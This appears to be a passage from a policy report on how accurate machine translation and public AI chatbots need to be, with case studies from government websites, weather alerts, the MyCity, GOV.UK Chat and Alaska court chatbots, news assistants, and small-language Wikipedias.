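The bureau attributes the cuts to falling demand for translation. That fall is harmless if departments are sending the same documents for post-editing, which takes less time, but it is a bad sign if they have stopped sending documents that the policy says a professional must check. Either way, the bureau would have less work and need fewer people. If the departments later started following the policy, the bureau might no longer have the staff to keep up, and experienced translators take years to replace.

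### Sending only doubtful passages to a person

If people can't check everything, software could choose what they check, as quality-estimation tools already do for many companies.

The task is harder than ordinary quality estimation because the software has to flag translations that change the meaning in a way that matters and ignore those that are merely clumsy. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested language models on this using three sets of English sentences and their German translations. Each model was scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. The table shows GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, before and after the researchers trained it on about 170,000 labelled examples.

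| Collection | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| WMT-21 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| WMT-22 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| SynCED-EnDe 2025 (partly artificial errors) | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The scores depend heavily on the collection. Chopra and colleagues explain that WMT-21 contains subtler changes of meaning, while the errors in WMT-22 are easier to spot. Hidden errors in a good modern translation are probably more like those in WMT-21. The training examples came from the same three collections as the test sentences, so a buyer with few labelled examples of its own documents should expect less improvement.

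To estimate what such a filter would do for an organisation, we can return to the example of 1,000 documents, 20 of them with a critical error, and a professional who catches 80% of the errors in the documents she checks. If the filter's misses and false alarms are equally common, the trained model's results on WMT-21 imply that it flags about 65% of faulty translations and 15% of correct ones. Its WMT-22 results imply about 91% and 0.5%.

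| What the professional checks | Documents checked | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 16 | 4 |
| A random sample | 160 | 3 | 17 |
| Flagged documents, filter as good as on WMT-21 | 160 | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged documents, filter as good as on WMT-22 | 23 | 15 | 5 |

Even with the weaker filter, the professional corrects about four times as many errors in 160 checks as she would by checking at random. But she never sees the errors the filter misses, so the overall *d* is the share of errors the filter catches (0.65) multiplied by the share of those she corrects (0.8), or 52%.

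Whether that is enough depends on how much harm an error would do. About 0.8% of the documents that the weaker filter leaves unflagged still have a critical error. In the earlier example, a check was worth paying for when the error rate was above 1%, so with those costs the organisation could reasonably leave these documents unchecked. If an error did ten times as much harm, the organisation should check them all. A filter is therefore a good way to spend a limited budget on internal reports or parking rules, but someone should still read every medicine leaflet.

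Current models are much stronger than the ones Chopra and colleagues tested, so a filter built today would very probably catch more errors. But the translations it has to check have also improved, and Garland and Berger's results suggest that better systems make errors that are harder to detect. A model that checks its own translation may also repeat the misreading that caused the error. An organisation that uses a filter can monitor what it misses by having translators also check a small random sample of unflagged documents. If they start finding reversed instructions in the sample, the filter is missing too much.

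## Machine-translated government pages and emergency warnings

In 2022, the English version of the Catalan health service's website advised the public to "Make arrangements in person with the healthcare system." The Catalan original said to do this remotely. Google Translate had dropped the "no" in *no presencial* ("not in person"), and the health service published the translation without checking it.

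An error like this can reach the public even if everyone involved acts reasonably. An agency adds automatic translation to its website because it is cheap and keeps up with changes to the original. Nobody on the staff reads every language offered, so a reversed instruction goes unnoticed. The agency adds a disclaimer that the translation may contain errors, which leaves readers to find them. Most readers can't, and those who are puzzled may not complain. One Japanese-speaking student who read parts of the Catalan site in English trusted the text "because it is from the government" and assumed that any problem lay in her own language skills.

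### The Catalan health service

The student was one of 19 people in a reader test reported in *Should raw machine translation be used for public-health information?* (Pym, Ayvazyan and Prioleau, 2022). The health service wrote its pages in Catalan, and a menu offered Spanish, English and French versions straight from Google Translate. Most of the paper's evidence comes from comparing these translations with the Catalan. Two students surveyed the COVID-19 pages, one in 2021 and the other in 2022. The paper concentrates on the English and French versions of the vaccination pages because Google already translated well between Catalan and Spanish.

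Almost all the basic information was understandable. The errors included these:

| What the Catalan meant | What the English version read |
|---|---|
| Deal with the health system remotely | "Make arrangements in person" |
| If your child has COVID-19, the child cannot be vaccinated | If your child has COVID-19, "you cannot be vaccinated" |
| Booster dose | "record dose" |
| If you are in quarantine | "If you are in your forties" |
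| Hand-gel dispensers | "Hydroalcoholic ice dispensers" |
| Health A–Z | "Hi AZ" |

Readers are unlikely to follow an instruction to wash their hands with ice, and those who have never heard of a "record dose" can at least ask what it is. But they can't see the errors in the first two rows, so a healthy parent could easily put off her own vaccination because her son had tested positive.

Most of the errors the first student found were still there a year later. The mistranslation "ice" had disappeared because the health service had changed the Catalan wording, but by then Pym and colleagues could find the phrase "hydroalcoholic ice dispensers" at some 67 hotels and public institutions. They also quote two English translations of the same Catalan sentence about people with COVID-19. One is clumsy but correctly rules out vaccinating them, while the other implies that some of them can be vaccinated.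 If a website retranslates a page whenever someone opens it, a check today may not cover what a visitor sees next month.

The paper includes no count of errors, and its examples tend to be those most obvious to the researchers and their readers, so comical mistakes are probably overrepresented. Google Translate has also improved since 2022. A better system would make fewer of these errors, but the health service would still have no way of knowing about the rest.

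Pym and colleagues would allow machine translation on public-health pages, but they recommend glossaries that force the right term for "booster", post-editing where the agency can afford it, and above all pre-editing, which means rewriting the original to prevent translation errors. When they replaced *de forma no presencial* with *en línia* ("online"), the English and French versions were both correct. Pre-editing usually takes longer than post-editing one translation, but a single change can fix every language, so they expect it to be worthwhile for a site with three or more. It still requires someone who can read the translations, since they found the problem phrases by tracing errors back to the original.

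Pym and colleagues mainly recommend that governments have a policy. Catalonia had rules about Catalan and Spanish but apparently none for services in other languages. One reason may be that, in official statistics, only 0.2% of the population, about 15,500 people, said they understood neither. Pym and colleagues think this figure is too low, because the survey asked about everyday conversation, which is easier than medical advice, and because the Catalan courts used interpreters more than 30,000 times in 2021.

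### Use without a policy in the West Midlands

Many organisations in the West Midlands of England have no policy either. In *Reaching multilingual communities*, Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez surveyed charities, community groups and local councils there between March 2024 and April 2025. They analysed 45 valid responses, 41 of them from people in management roles. Not everyone answered every question.

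| Response | Number |
|---|---|
| Organisation uses machine translation | 24 of 41 |
| Accuracy is important in deciding whether to use it | 32 of 34 |
| Machine translation is accurate | 20 of 34 |
| Uses it for lack of a better alternative | 19 of 34 |
| Organisation has a translation policy | 5 of 36 |
| Has had training in machine translation | 2 of 34 |

Nearly everyone cared about accuracy, but few organisations had given their staff a way to judge it. Ten of 40 respondents said their organisation used raw machine translation for its website. Some used it for health or legal pages, though no council used it for legal pages. Five of 22 had used machine translation in urgent or serious situations, such as helping someone at a hospital or police station.

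Council staff were the most worried about the risks. Six of the eight who answered called machine translation risky, but only two of eight could confirm that their council had a policy, and five did not know. Some colleagues at the same organisation disagreed about whether it used machine translation. Orrego-Carmona and colleagues argue that without a policy, responsibility for errors passes to staff and then to the people they serve, without anyone acknowledging it. They recommend a basic policy that sets out where machine translation is acceptable, who is accountable for its quality, and how staff can report problems. Canada's policy on GCtranslate at least specifies which kinds of document need a professional translator.

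The survey's sample is small and does not include the people who read the translations. Managers who volunteer for such a survey are probably more interested in translation than most, so the typical organisation may be even less prepared.

### The US National Weather Service

The US National Weather Service took much more care. An estimated 26 million people in the United States have limited English, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Bilingual forecasters used to translate by hand on top of their normal work. This took at least an hour, a former employee told MSU Denver RED in *Lives at risk without translated storm and fire alerts, experts warn*.

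*From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the National Weather Service built an automatic translation system with the technology company LILT. In a nine-month pilot, they trained a model on hurricane bulletins that the San Juan office in Puerto Rico had already translated into Spanish. San Juan's forecasters then corrected the model's drafts of new bulletins. The system stored each translated sentence that a person had reviewed and reused it whenever the identical English sentence came up. By 2023, translating a public hurricane advisory took five to seven minutes, down from 45 minutes to an hour.

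The team also looked for words that all Spanish speakers would understand. San Juan's forecasters called a thunderstorm a *tronada*, which is accurate, but Cuban and Mexican colleagues did not recognise the word. The model now uses *tormenta* or *tormenta eléctrica*.

The Spanish model scored 99% in 2023 on LILT's own measure of how closely the model's suggestions match the human translator's final text. LILT calculates this score only when a person edits the translation. Urgent warnings, which people have the least time to question, go through a separate, fully automatic mode, so the score is little evidence of their accuracy.

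The service had to devise its own check for these translations. A second model, with no special training in weather, translates each one back into English, and software scores how closely the result matches the original. Staff can then look into the kinds of warning that score badly. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but the scores can be misleading. For the phrase "Tropical Weather Outlook", the Spanish translation was identical to the human one but scored 0.72 out of 1 on COMET, one of the service's two main measures. The French translation scored 0.94, even though it used the word for "forecast" where the human translator had used the word for "outlook". Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues chose this phrase only to illustrate how the measures behave, and scores for whole warnings are probably more reliable.

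Readers can also give each translation a thumbs up or down, and a human reviewer corrects those that get a thumbs down. Many agencies lack a complaint channel like this. It works best for catching odd wording, and the team warns that readers may not notice omissions. The team has not published an error rate for the unreviewed warnings or an analysis of the ratings.

Third-party software can also add errors after an agency publishes a message. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated a correct Spanish post by the National Hurricane Center into English and rendered the Spanish term for "storm surge" as "cyclonic dizziness".

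The National Weather Service's contract with LILT expired in March 2025, and the service suspended its translations. According to MeriTalk, a new rule requiring department-level review of contracts over $100,000 had delayed the renewal. The service signed a revised contract about three weeks later, and Eos' *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice* (2025) quotes an announcement that translations would be back by 28 April. Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the contract's yearly amount fell from about $1 million to $600,000. Officials said this left limited room to improve the models.

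Other agencies depended on the translations. PBS's *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages* quotes an emergency manager in King County, Washington, whose group relied on them for its own multilingual alerts. Grist reviewed an internal memo showing that the Weather Service had stopped Spanish radio translations in its southern region, home to 77 million people, and did not plan to return to its earlier method.

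In December 2025, 36 local National Weather Service offices, about a quarter of the total, and the National Hurricane Center were offering AI translations in five languages. A 2026 poster by Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*, gives 31 offices and up to 12 languages, though the two counts may not be comparable. GAO found that the project had no measurable performance goals and recommended setting some. The service agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. The goals could usefully include an acceptance threshold, such as a maximum rate of critical errors in unreviewed tornado warnings.

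### Alert templates

The Weather Service does not use AI for the emergency alerts it sends to mobile phones. Its Spanish alerts use templates, which it developed with two other federal agencies to avoid characters that wireless carriers don't support. From 2028, the Federal Communications Commission will require carriers to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages.

A template is fixed wording, sometimes with blanks for details such as a place or time. Translators can spend days on a single sentence and ask native speakers to test it, and every later alert uses the checked version. A mistake in the template would also appear in every alert, but the agency has months to find it before the next emergency.

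Templates are inflexible. Officials can use one to warn people of a nearby tornado and tell them to take shelter, but not to tell them that the bridge on the usual route out of town has collapsed. State and local alerts may include this sort of information, such as evacuation orders. GAO found that most state and local alerts sent to phones between December 2019 and December 2024 were only in English.

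The Weather Service's AI system works partly like a set of templates, reusing sentences that people have already reviewed and composing a new translation only when a forecaster writes something new. Forecasters are more likely to do that in an unusual emergency, so the least-tested wording may appear when a mistake would do the most harm. An agency could reduce this risk by using a template for the lifesaving instruction and machine translation for the details that follow.

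### Testing which languages are good enough

An agency can test a translation system before an emergency to find out which languages it handles well enough to be useful. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* tested Google's and Microsoft's translation services, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 2,100 sentences, mostly about COVID-19, in more than 30 languages. Aid organisations had needed many of these languages during the pandemic.

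The paper scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. It counted a score of 30 or more as usable and 25 to 30 as borderline. This threshold comes from a rule of thumb in Google's documentation, where 30 to 40 means "understandable to good translations". The table gives the best 2025 score among the four systems for six of the languages.

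| Language | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Lingala | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| Urdu | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Hausa | 27.4 | 39.7 |
| Dari | 18.5 | 38.4 |

The systems translate better into English than from it. About half of the languages that aid organisations had marked as priorities reached a score of 30 into English, but none did from English. A doctor might find the English translation of a Dari-speaking patient's words usable, but a health agency should not rely on any of these systems to publish advice in Dari. The paper describes Hausa and Lingala in one passage as usable in both directions, but its own scores for translation from English into these languages are borderline.

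The results also changed over time. Microsoft's score from English into Lingala fell from 32.1 in 2023 to 28.4 in 2025, and its score for Arabic fell from 30.3 to 25.2. An aid organisation that approved the system for either language in 2023 and never repeated the test would have been using a system that no longer passed by 2025. The paper doesn't identify why the scores fell. Microsoft's Hausa score rose from 16.0 to 25.2 over the same period.

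By the paper's own account, BLEU is a crude basis for a threshold. Like the word error rate, it gives no extra weight to critical errors. Scores are also hard to compare between languages. The paper suggests, for example, that Burmese may have scored badly partly because its writing does not separate words in the way BLEU requires. Some of the highest scores may be too high because the test sentences were in the systems' training data. No human evaluators checked the results, and newer models may do better.

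Still, the test takes few resources and can rule languages out. A very low score is a good reason not to publish raw translations in that language. Even if a language passes, the agency needs bilingual reviewers to check a sample for critical errors before it relies on the system for health advice.

### Disclaimers that make only the English official

Agencies often publish raw machine translation with a notice that only the original is authoritative. *Machine Translation Software in Agencies' Websites and Mobile Apps* (2023), guidance from Washington DC's Office of Human Rights, is more careful than most of the practices described above. A city agency must have a good reason for using machine translation and must apply for a waiver. The office does not endorse the technology but accepts that it is efficient for agencies with few resources. It wants qualified translators to review the output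 and professionals to translate any linked documents.

The guide also strongly advises agencies to add a disclaimer. Its sample wording, for which it cites Google's attribution requirements, makes the English version the official text and any discrepancies in the translation "not binding". Suppose a city's English web page gives a deadline of 13 May and the Spanish version gives 30 May. Under the disclaimer, a resident who relies on the Spanish page and applies on 20 May is late.

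The Weather Service's notice is similar: "If there is any doubt, the English text is always the authorized version." This helps bilingual readers, but people who depend on the translation have no reason to doubt it when an error isn't apparent. In Catalonia, the disclaimer itself was mistranslated. According to the original, Google Translate had produced every version except the Catalan one, but the English version referred to "the Catalan language versions of this website".

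*Lost in Translation*, a 2012 article on the federal site Digital.gov, warned US government web managers that a disclaimer on a machine-translated page "works for the agency" but not for the person trying to get something done.

Agencies need a rule for when a translation conflicts with the original, and readers should know that a machine translated the page. A more useful notice would also give a phone number for someone who speaks the reader's language. For deadlines and fees, the agency could promise not to penalise anyone who relied on its translation. The agency would then bear some of the consequences of its errors, which would give it a reason to have someone check those details.

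### When the alternative is no translation

The best argument for publishing unchecked translations is that many people would otherwise get a translation too late or not at all. According to Smart Cities Dive, officials at two regional weather offices told GAO that AI was the only way to translate effectively in real time. Bozeman (2024), in slides for the Weather Service, noted that a translated tornado warning "does no good if it takes 15 min to translate"; the AI takes about one minute.

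This argument is convincing for tornado warnings in Spanish. The service trained the model on the narrow vocabulary of weather reports, and any error has to be weighed against the risk that a warning might arrive after the tornado. Staff can still check a sample afterwards and correct the model. The argument is weaker for hurricanes, because there are usually days of notice. In the San Juan pilot, forecasters had an hour to review and edit each translation before the system sent it out.

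Speed also mattered in Catalonia, where the health service's English vaccination brochure from October 2021 was well translated but still did not mention boosters in June 2022. The machine-translated pages had the latest information, although they called a booster a "record dose". That justifies publishing a machine translation on the day the rules change, but not leaving it unchecked for months when a translator would have needed only a few minutes to correct the instruction to come in person.

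People in the West Midlands who have no alternative have good reason to use a phone translation app for everyday conversation, where both speakers can ask again if something sounds wrong. At a hospital or police station, where an error could do much more harm, staff should first check whether a telephone interpreter is available.

The evidence for the argument is weakest for small languages, although the argument is most tempting there because they have the fewest translators. Microsoft had the best score from English into Somali, 17.0, and a translation that poor may not give a reader even the gist. A few carefully checked sentences, or a recorded message from a Somali speaker, would probably help more than a whole website of unedited machine translation.

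Whether an agency has an alternative to AI translation also depends on what it has kept. LILT's system replaced manual translations that the Weather Service considered unsustainable, according to NewsNation's *National Weather Service to resume translating its products for non-English speakers*. When the contract lapsed, local broadcasters who had used the AI translations had to provide their own. An agency that relies on one vendor to translate its warnings should keep checked templates in case the service stops.

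## Public chatbots, news summaries and small-language Wikipedias

A chatbot writes new text for each question, often from several web pages at once, so its answer has no original to check it against, as a machine-translated health page does. A checker therefore first has to work out which official rules apply.

Many public chatbots search for relevant text before they write, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) explains how the British government's chatbot does this. Software splits government web pages into short sections and finds those closest in meaning to the user's question. A language model then writes an answer from these sections, and other software checks it. Using government pages keeps out much of the nonsense on the wider internet. But if the search misses a section containing an exception, the model can accurately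 restate everything it received and still give the wrong answer.

LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes, describes a wrong rule and a missing exception in the chatbot's answers. In May 2026 the group asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and the chatbot said it would not. UK tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax. The group also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment. The answer began with "No", which is right only if the person's total income is £35,000 or less. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold, but a reader in a hurry might miss that.

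Both errors are hidden and could cost someone money. Links to official pages help people who open them, but people who find those pages hard to use are the most likely to use a chatbot.

### Three launches compared

New York City, the British government and the Alaska court system each had to decide when a chatbot was accurate enough for the public.

| | MyCity (New York) | GOV.UK Chat (UK) | AVA (Alaska) |
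|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Business rules, later other city services | All published government guidance | Probate, the court process for a dead person's estate |
| Who set the bar | City technology office | Government Digital Service | Court system |
| Known testing | One-page summary of a 2023 test | Public pilots, with expert and automated grading | 91 questions, later cut to 15, graded by the project team |
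| Accuracy figure | Over 95%, disputed by auditors | 90% | None published |
| Public launch | September 2023 | May 2026 | January 2026 |
| Latest known status | Removed by February 2026 | In the GOV.UK app, still "experimental" in August 2026 | Online in May 2026 |

### MyCity

New York's Office of Technology and Innovation ran the MyCity project and decided when its chatbot was ready. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the office's one-page test summary was too vague to show whether anyone had tested for wrong or inconsistent answers. The city required pages to respond in less than three seconds on average before launch, but the audit mentions no equivalent minimum for accuracy.

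The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes journalists' tests from 2024 in which the chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also told users that shops could refuse cash, although a city law from 2020 requires them to accept it. These answers read like ordinary business advice, and the shopkeepers most likely to ask were probably those who didn't know the law well enough to spot the mistakes.

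Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems but said the chatbot needed real-world experience to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Business owners who used it risked breaking the law while the city looked for errors, which made testing on the public harder to justify than it would be for a restaurant finder. The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, although the chatbot's purpose was to advise business owners on city rules.

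The technology office later claimed that more than 95% of answers were accurate. The auditors objected that it had divided by the number of questions "recorded" instead of the number asked. For example, if users ask 1,000 questions, the office records 900 of them, and 860 of the answers are accurate, the accuracy rate is about 96% of recorded questions but 86% of all questions. The auditors divided by all questions asked and got weekly rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Their figures may be too low if some of the unrecorded questions got good answers.

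The auditors and the office also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors emphasised that 71% of ratings were negative, while the office said that negative feedback made up about 2.25% of all responses. Both percentages are based on much the same complaints. Neither is an error rate, because unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating, and users who don't realise they were misled have no reason to complain.

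In the auditors' own tests, the chatbot refused a question about business waste and then answered the identical question in detail. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" or making small grammar mistakes could also change the response. The auditors warned that the sensitivity to grammar could put people with learning disabilities or limited English at a disadvantage.

The Markup reported that the city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, with a notice that its "beta test has ended". The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had suggested cutting it after reading the journalists' reports. The city removed the chatbot because of press coverage and a budget gap, although its own accuracy reports had supported keeping it.

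The city has since been slow to set up a regulator for its own systems. A city law requires a new office to assess the algorithms that agencies use and to handle public complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July. In August, state auditors found that the city had only partially implemented their 2023 recommendations on government AI (McDonough, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026).

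### GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service took much longer to launch its chatbot. It built a prototype in July 2023, found problems with accuracy and safety in early tests, and ran two public pilots before releasing the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app. It judged each version on six criteria, including whether answers stuck to the official guidance, got the facts right and included all necessary details. A new version had to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others.

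That rule ensures progress but doesn't determine when a system is good enough to release. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the team then felt confident enough to widen access. It gives no minimum score that the chatbot had to reach.

The 90% figure is probably stricter than New York's 95%. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content. Many of the failed answers covered only part of the question. An incomplete answer about passport photos may do no harm, but the answer about the winter heating payment was also incomplete. The published figure doesn't show how many failures could cause serious harm.

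GOV.UK Chat also leaves some questions unanswered. It answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies only to the answers it gives, then

0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79

so about 79% of these questions get an accurate answer, 9% get an inaccurate one and 12% get none. Declining to answer is often the right choice, since someone who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere. The Government Digital Service says openly that a partial answer or none is better than misleading information.

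The pilots had more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions, but the team analysed only 45 survey responses from the later pilot, which ran inside the app. Of those respondents, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied.

Whether 90% is good enough depends partly on how well people do without the chatbot. Some would phone a helpline, and others would search the website and misread a page. The Government Digital Service reports that its chatbot answers government questions more accurately than widely used consumer assistants, which many people would otherwise ask. It does not report how often people find the right answer by reading the website.

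The Government Digital Service announced the chatbot's official launch on 14 May 2026, in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026). *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app then had 563,000 registered users, who could choose whether to turn the chatbot on. In August, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) still called it an "experimental AI tool". That label is a fair warning, but LITRG reminds readers that taxpayers are still responsible for following the rules, and advises them to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers.

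### The Alaska court assistant

Alaska's court system chose a much narrower subject, probate, for its chatbot. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) is mainly for people who have no lawyer and may recently have lost a relative. The court system built it with LawDroid, a legal technology company, using a grant from the National Center for State Courts.

The project's leaders told NBC News in January 2026 that the chatbot needed to be completely accurate, which they found very hard to achieve. In one test, it recommended the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, which has none. Cyberjustice's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* describes more serious failures in the first round of 91 test questions, when the chatbot inferred incorrect legal principles.

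Runyon (2025), in *Chatbots for justice*, described AVA as in its final testing phase in February 2025, but the court did not release it until January 2026. The team graded the chatbot's answer to each test question for accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid then refined the system. After several rounds, the team cut the test questions to 15 key ones for continued checks, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers.

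A short list of questions is practical because staff can repeat it whenever the model or the court's web pages change, but a perfect score on it is weak evidence of near-perfect accuracy. By the formula for clean tests given earlier, 15 correct answers out of 15 are compatible with an error rate of up to 18%, and 91 out of 91 with a rate of up to about 3%. The true uncertainty is larger because the developers had been improving the chatbot on these questions. A better test would include questions the developers had never seen.

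The Alaska Court System has published no accuracy figure for its chatbot. On its *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page, the court tells users that the chatbot may make mistakes and that they should check its answers against the linked pages. The developers aimed for perfection, but the court released an imperfect chatbot and left users to catch its errors. The court keeps transcripts and says outside organisations may audit them, which would provide an accuracy figure.

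AVA's narrow scope is still an advantage, because court staff can read every page the chatbot relies on and recognise a bad answer about probate. GOV.UK Chat covers hundreds of thousands of pages, and no single expert knows them all.

### AI assistants and the news

People also ask general-purpose AI assistants about the news. No public body approves these systems for this purpose, so their developers set the threshold. News organisations, whose names appear in the answers, have mostly had to measure the errors after release.

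The largest such study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published with the BBC in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assessed each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, and whether it separated fact from opinion.

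| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Significant sourcing problem | 31% |
| Significant accuracy problem | 20% |

Sourcing problems included missing sources and claims that the cited article does not support. These are a particular danger when an assistant composes its own text. If it attributes an invented detail to the BBC, a reader who trusts the BBC will probably believe it, and the BBC may get the blame. Accuracy problems included outdated facts, with some assistants still naming Francis as pope weeks after he died.

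Gemini raised the headline figure of 45% considerably. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the other three assistants had them in 30% to 37%. The researchers also asked the assistants to use the participating broadcaster's reporting where possible, which made misattribution easier to check but may have produced more sourcing errors than an ordinary question would. The journalists who graded the answers had an interest in how their own organisations' work was used, but they were also well placed to notice when an assistant misquoted it.

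The 20% figure comes closest to measuring accuracy as this report uses the term. That is still a high rate for questions about the news, but it applies to free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025, and all four companies have since replaced their models.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a more recent test by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found mixed results. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded repeated answers to 22 of them. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claims about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But chatbots sometimes presented old rules as current. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so an accurate account of the English rule could mislead a reader in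 Scotland.

### Apple's news notifications

Readers have even less chance of noticing an error in a notification. In late 2024, Apple introduced software that condensed several phone notifications into one short summary. In December, a summary of BBC News notifications falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this, but the summary appeared under its name, so readers had good reason to think that BBC journalists had written it.

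The BBC complained, and further errors followed. One summary described the darts player Luke Littler as world champion before he had played the final. In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back later that year as an optional feature, with a warning that a summary could change a headline's meaning.

In this case readers could open the notification and check the original headlines, but the summary was supposed to save them from doing that. Apple had set the threshold by releasing the feature, while the BBC, whose reputation was at stake, could only complain. The BBC could at least see the error and had enough influence to get a response, which a small-town newspaper might not have had.

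### Small-language Wikipedias

Errors on Wikipedia can last much longer than errors in a notification. Volunteers write and edit its several hundred language editions and set the threshold for what stays. This works well when many volunteers read the language. In a small edition, someone who doesn't speak the language can publish hundreds of machine-translated articles before anyone who can judge them sees one.

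In September 2025, MIT Technology Review published an investigation by the journalist Jacob Judah into several small-language Wikipedias. Volunteers working on four African-language editions told him that 40% to 60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine examined the edition in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

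The Inuktitut figure comes from an audit, so it is stronger evidence than the African percentages, which are estimates by people who know their editions well. Neither is a measured error rate, because an uncorrected machine translation can still be right, though it often won't be for languages with little training data.

Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, took over managing the Greenlandic Wikipedia and found that nearly all of its roughly 1,500 articles came from people who did not speak the language. One article gave Canada's population as 41. Wehr deleted most of the edition, but people kept adding new machine translations, and he eventually asked Wikipedia's language committee to close it. The committee agreed in 2025.

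Closing an edition removes the bad text, but it also takes away a place where speakers could write. Fluent speakers of Inari Saami, an Indigenous language of Finland spoken by a few hundred people, have kept their edition useful by correcting its articles. That takes steady work from a very small community. A safeguard that takes less work would be to stop new accounts from publishing machine translations in bulk until a speaker has approved a sample.

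People also write poor articles without machine translation. In 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written many thousands of articles for the Scots Wikipedia, largely by respelling English. In all these cases, nobody who knew the language checked the text, and machine translation lets people produce unchecked text much faster.

### From bad articles to the next translation system

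Bad articles could also make future translation systems worse, in a loop with four steps:

1. Someone publishes an unchecked machine translation on Wikipedia.
2. Other websites and data collections copy it.
3. A developer trains a translation system on the copied text.
4. People use the new system to write more articles.

The loop is more dangerous for small languages because they have less good text to dilute the bad. A few hundred faulty articles would be a tiny fraction of the millions on English Wikipedia, but they could be a substantial share of everything online in Greenlandic.

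Researchers have measured parts of the loop. In *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer and colleagues had people inspect 205 web-based collections of text used to train language systems. At least 15 had no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. The worst collections were mainly in languages with few resources. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson and colleagues studied 6.4 billion sentences from the web and found that 57% belonged to sets of translations in three or more languages. These multi-language translations were worse than those in only two languages, and they made up a larger share of the text in small languages. Thompson and colleagues inferred from this pattern that machines had produced most of them, since web pages rarely state how they were translated.

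The last step, from faulty Wikipedia articles to worse translations, is also an inference. Developers do train on Wikipedia, and bad training data can harm a system, but no one seems to have shown that the faulty articles in a particular edition made a particular translation system worse, or by how much. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical systems, one with the suspect articles and one without, and having speakers of the language compare the translations. The fall in Microsoft's score for translating English into Lingala, described in the previous section, could be due to faulty articles, but it could also be due to a change in the model unrelated to Wikipedia.

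Developers can weaken the loop by filtering out likely machine translations before training. But filters are harder to build for small languages because they also need good training examples.

### Have newer models reduced these errors?

Chatbots and news assistants in major languages have probably improved. The clearest case is GOV.UK Chat, whose accuracy rose from 76% to 90% by March 2026. The Government Digital Service attributes the rise partly to better underlying models and partly to its own data scientists' work. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of the answers it graded in its first study, from December 2024, and in 37% of those it graded for the European study about six months later. The two rounds used different questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

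Better models help less when the problem is in the text they are given. If a government page still shows last year's threshold, a stronger model will still give the wrong figure, even if it explains it more clearly. It can also still leave out exceptions if the search keeps missing the page that lists them.

Small-language Wikipedias have no comparable before-and-after figures. Newer systems may well translate into some of these languages better, but they also make it easier to publish text that looks right to someone who can't read the language. A better system also won't correct the flawed articles already online, which someone who reads the language still has to find.

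## Minimum accuracy rules in existing law

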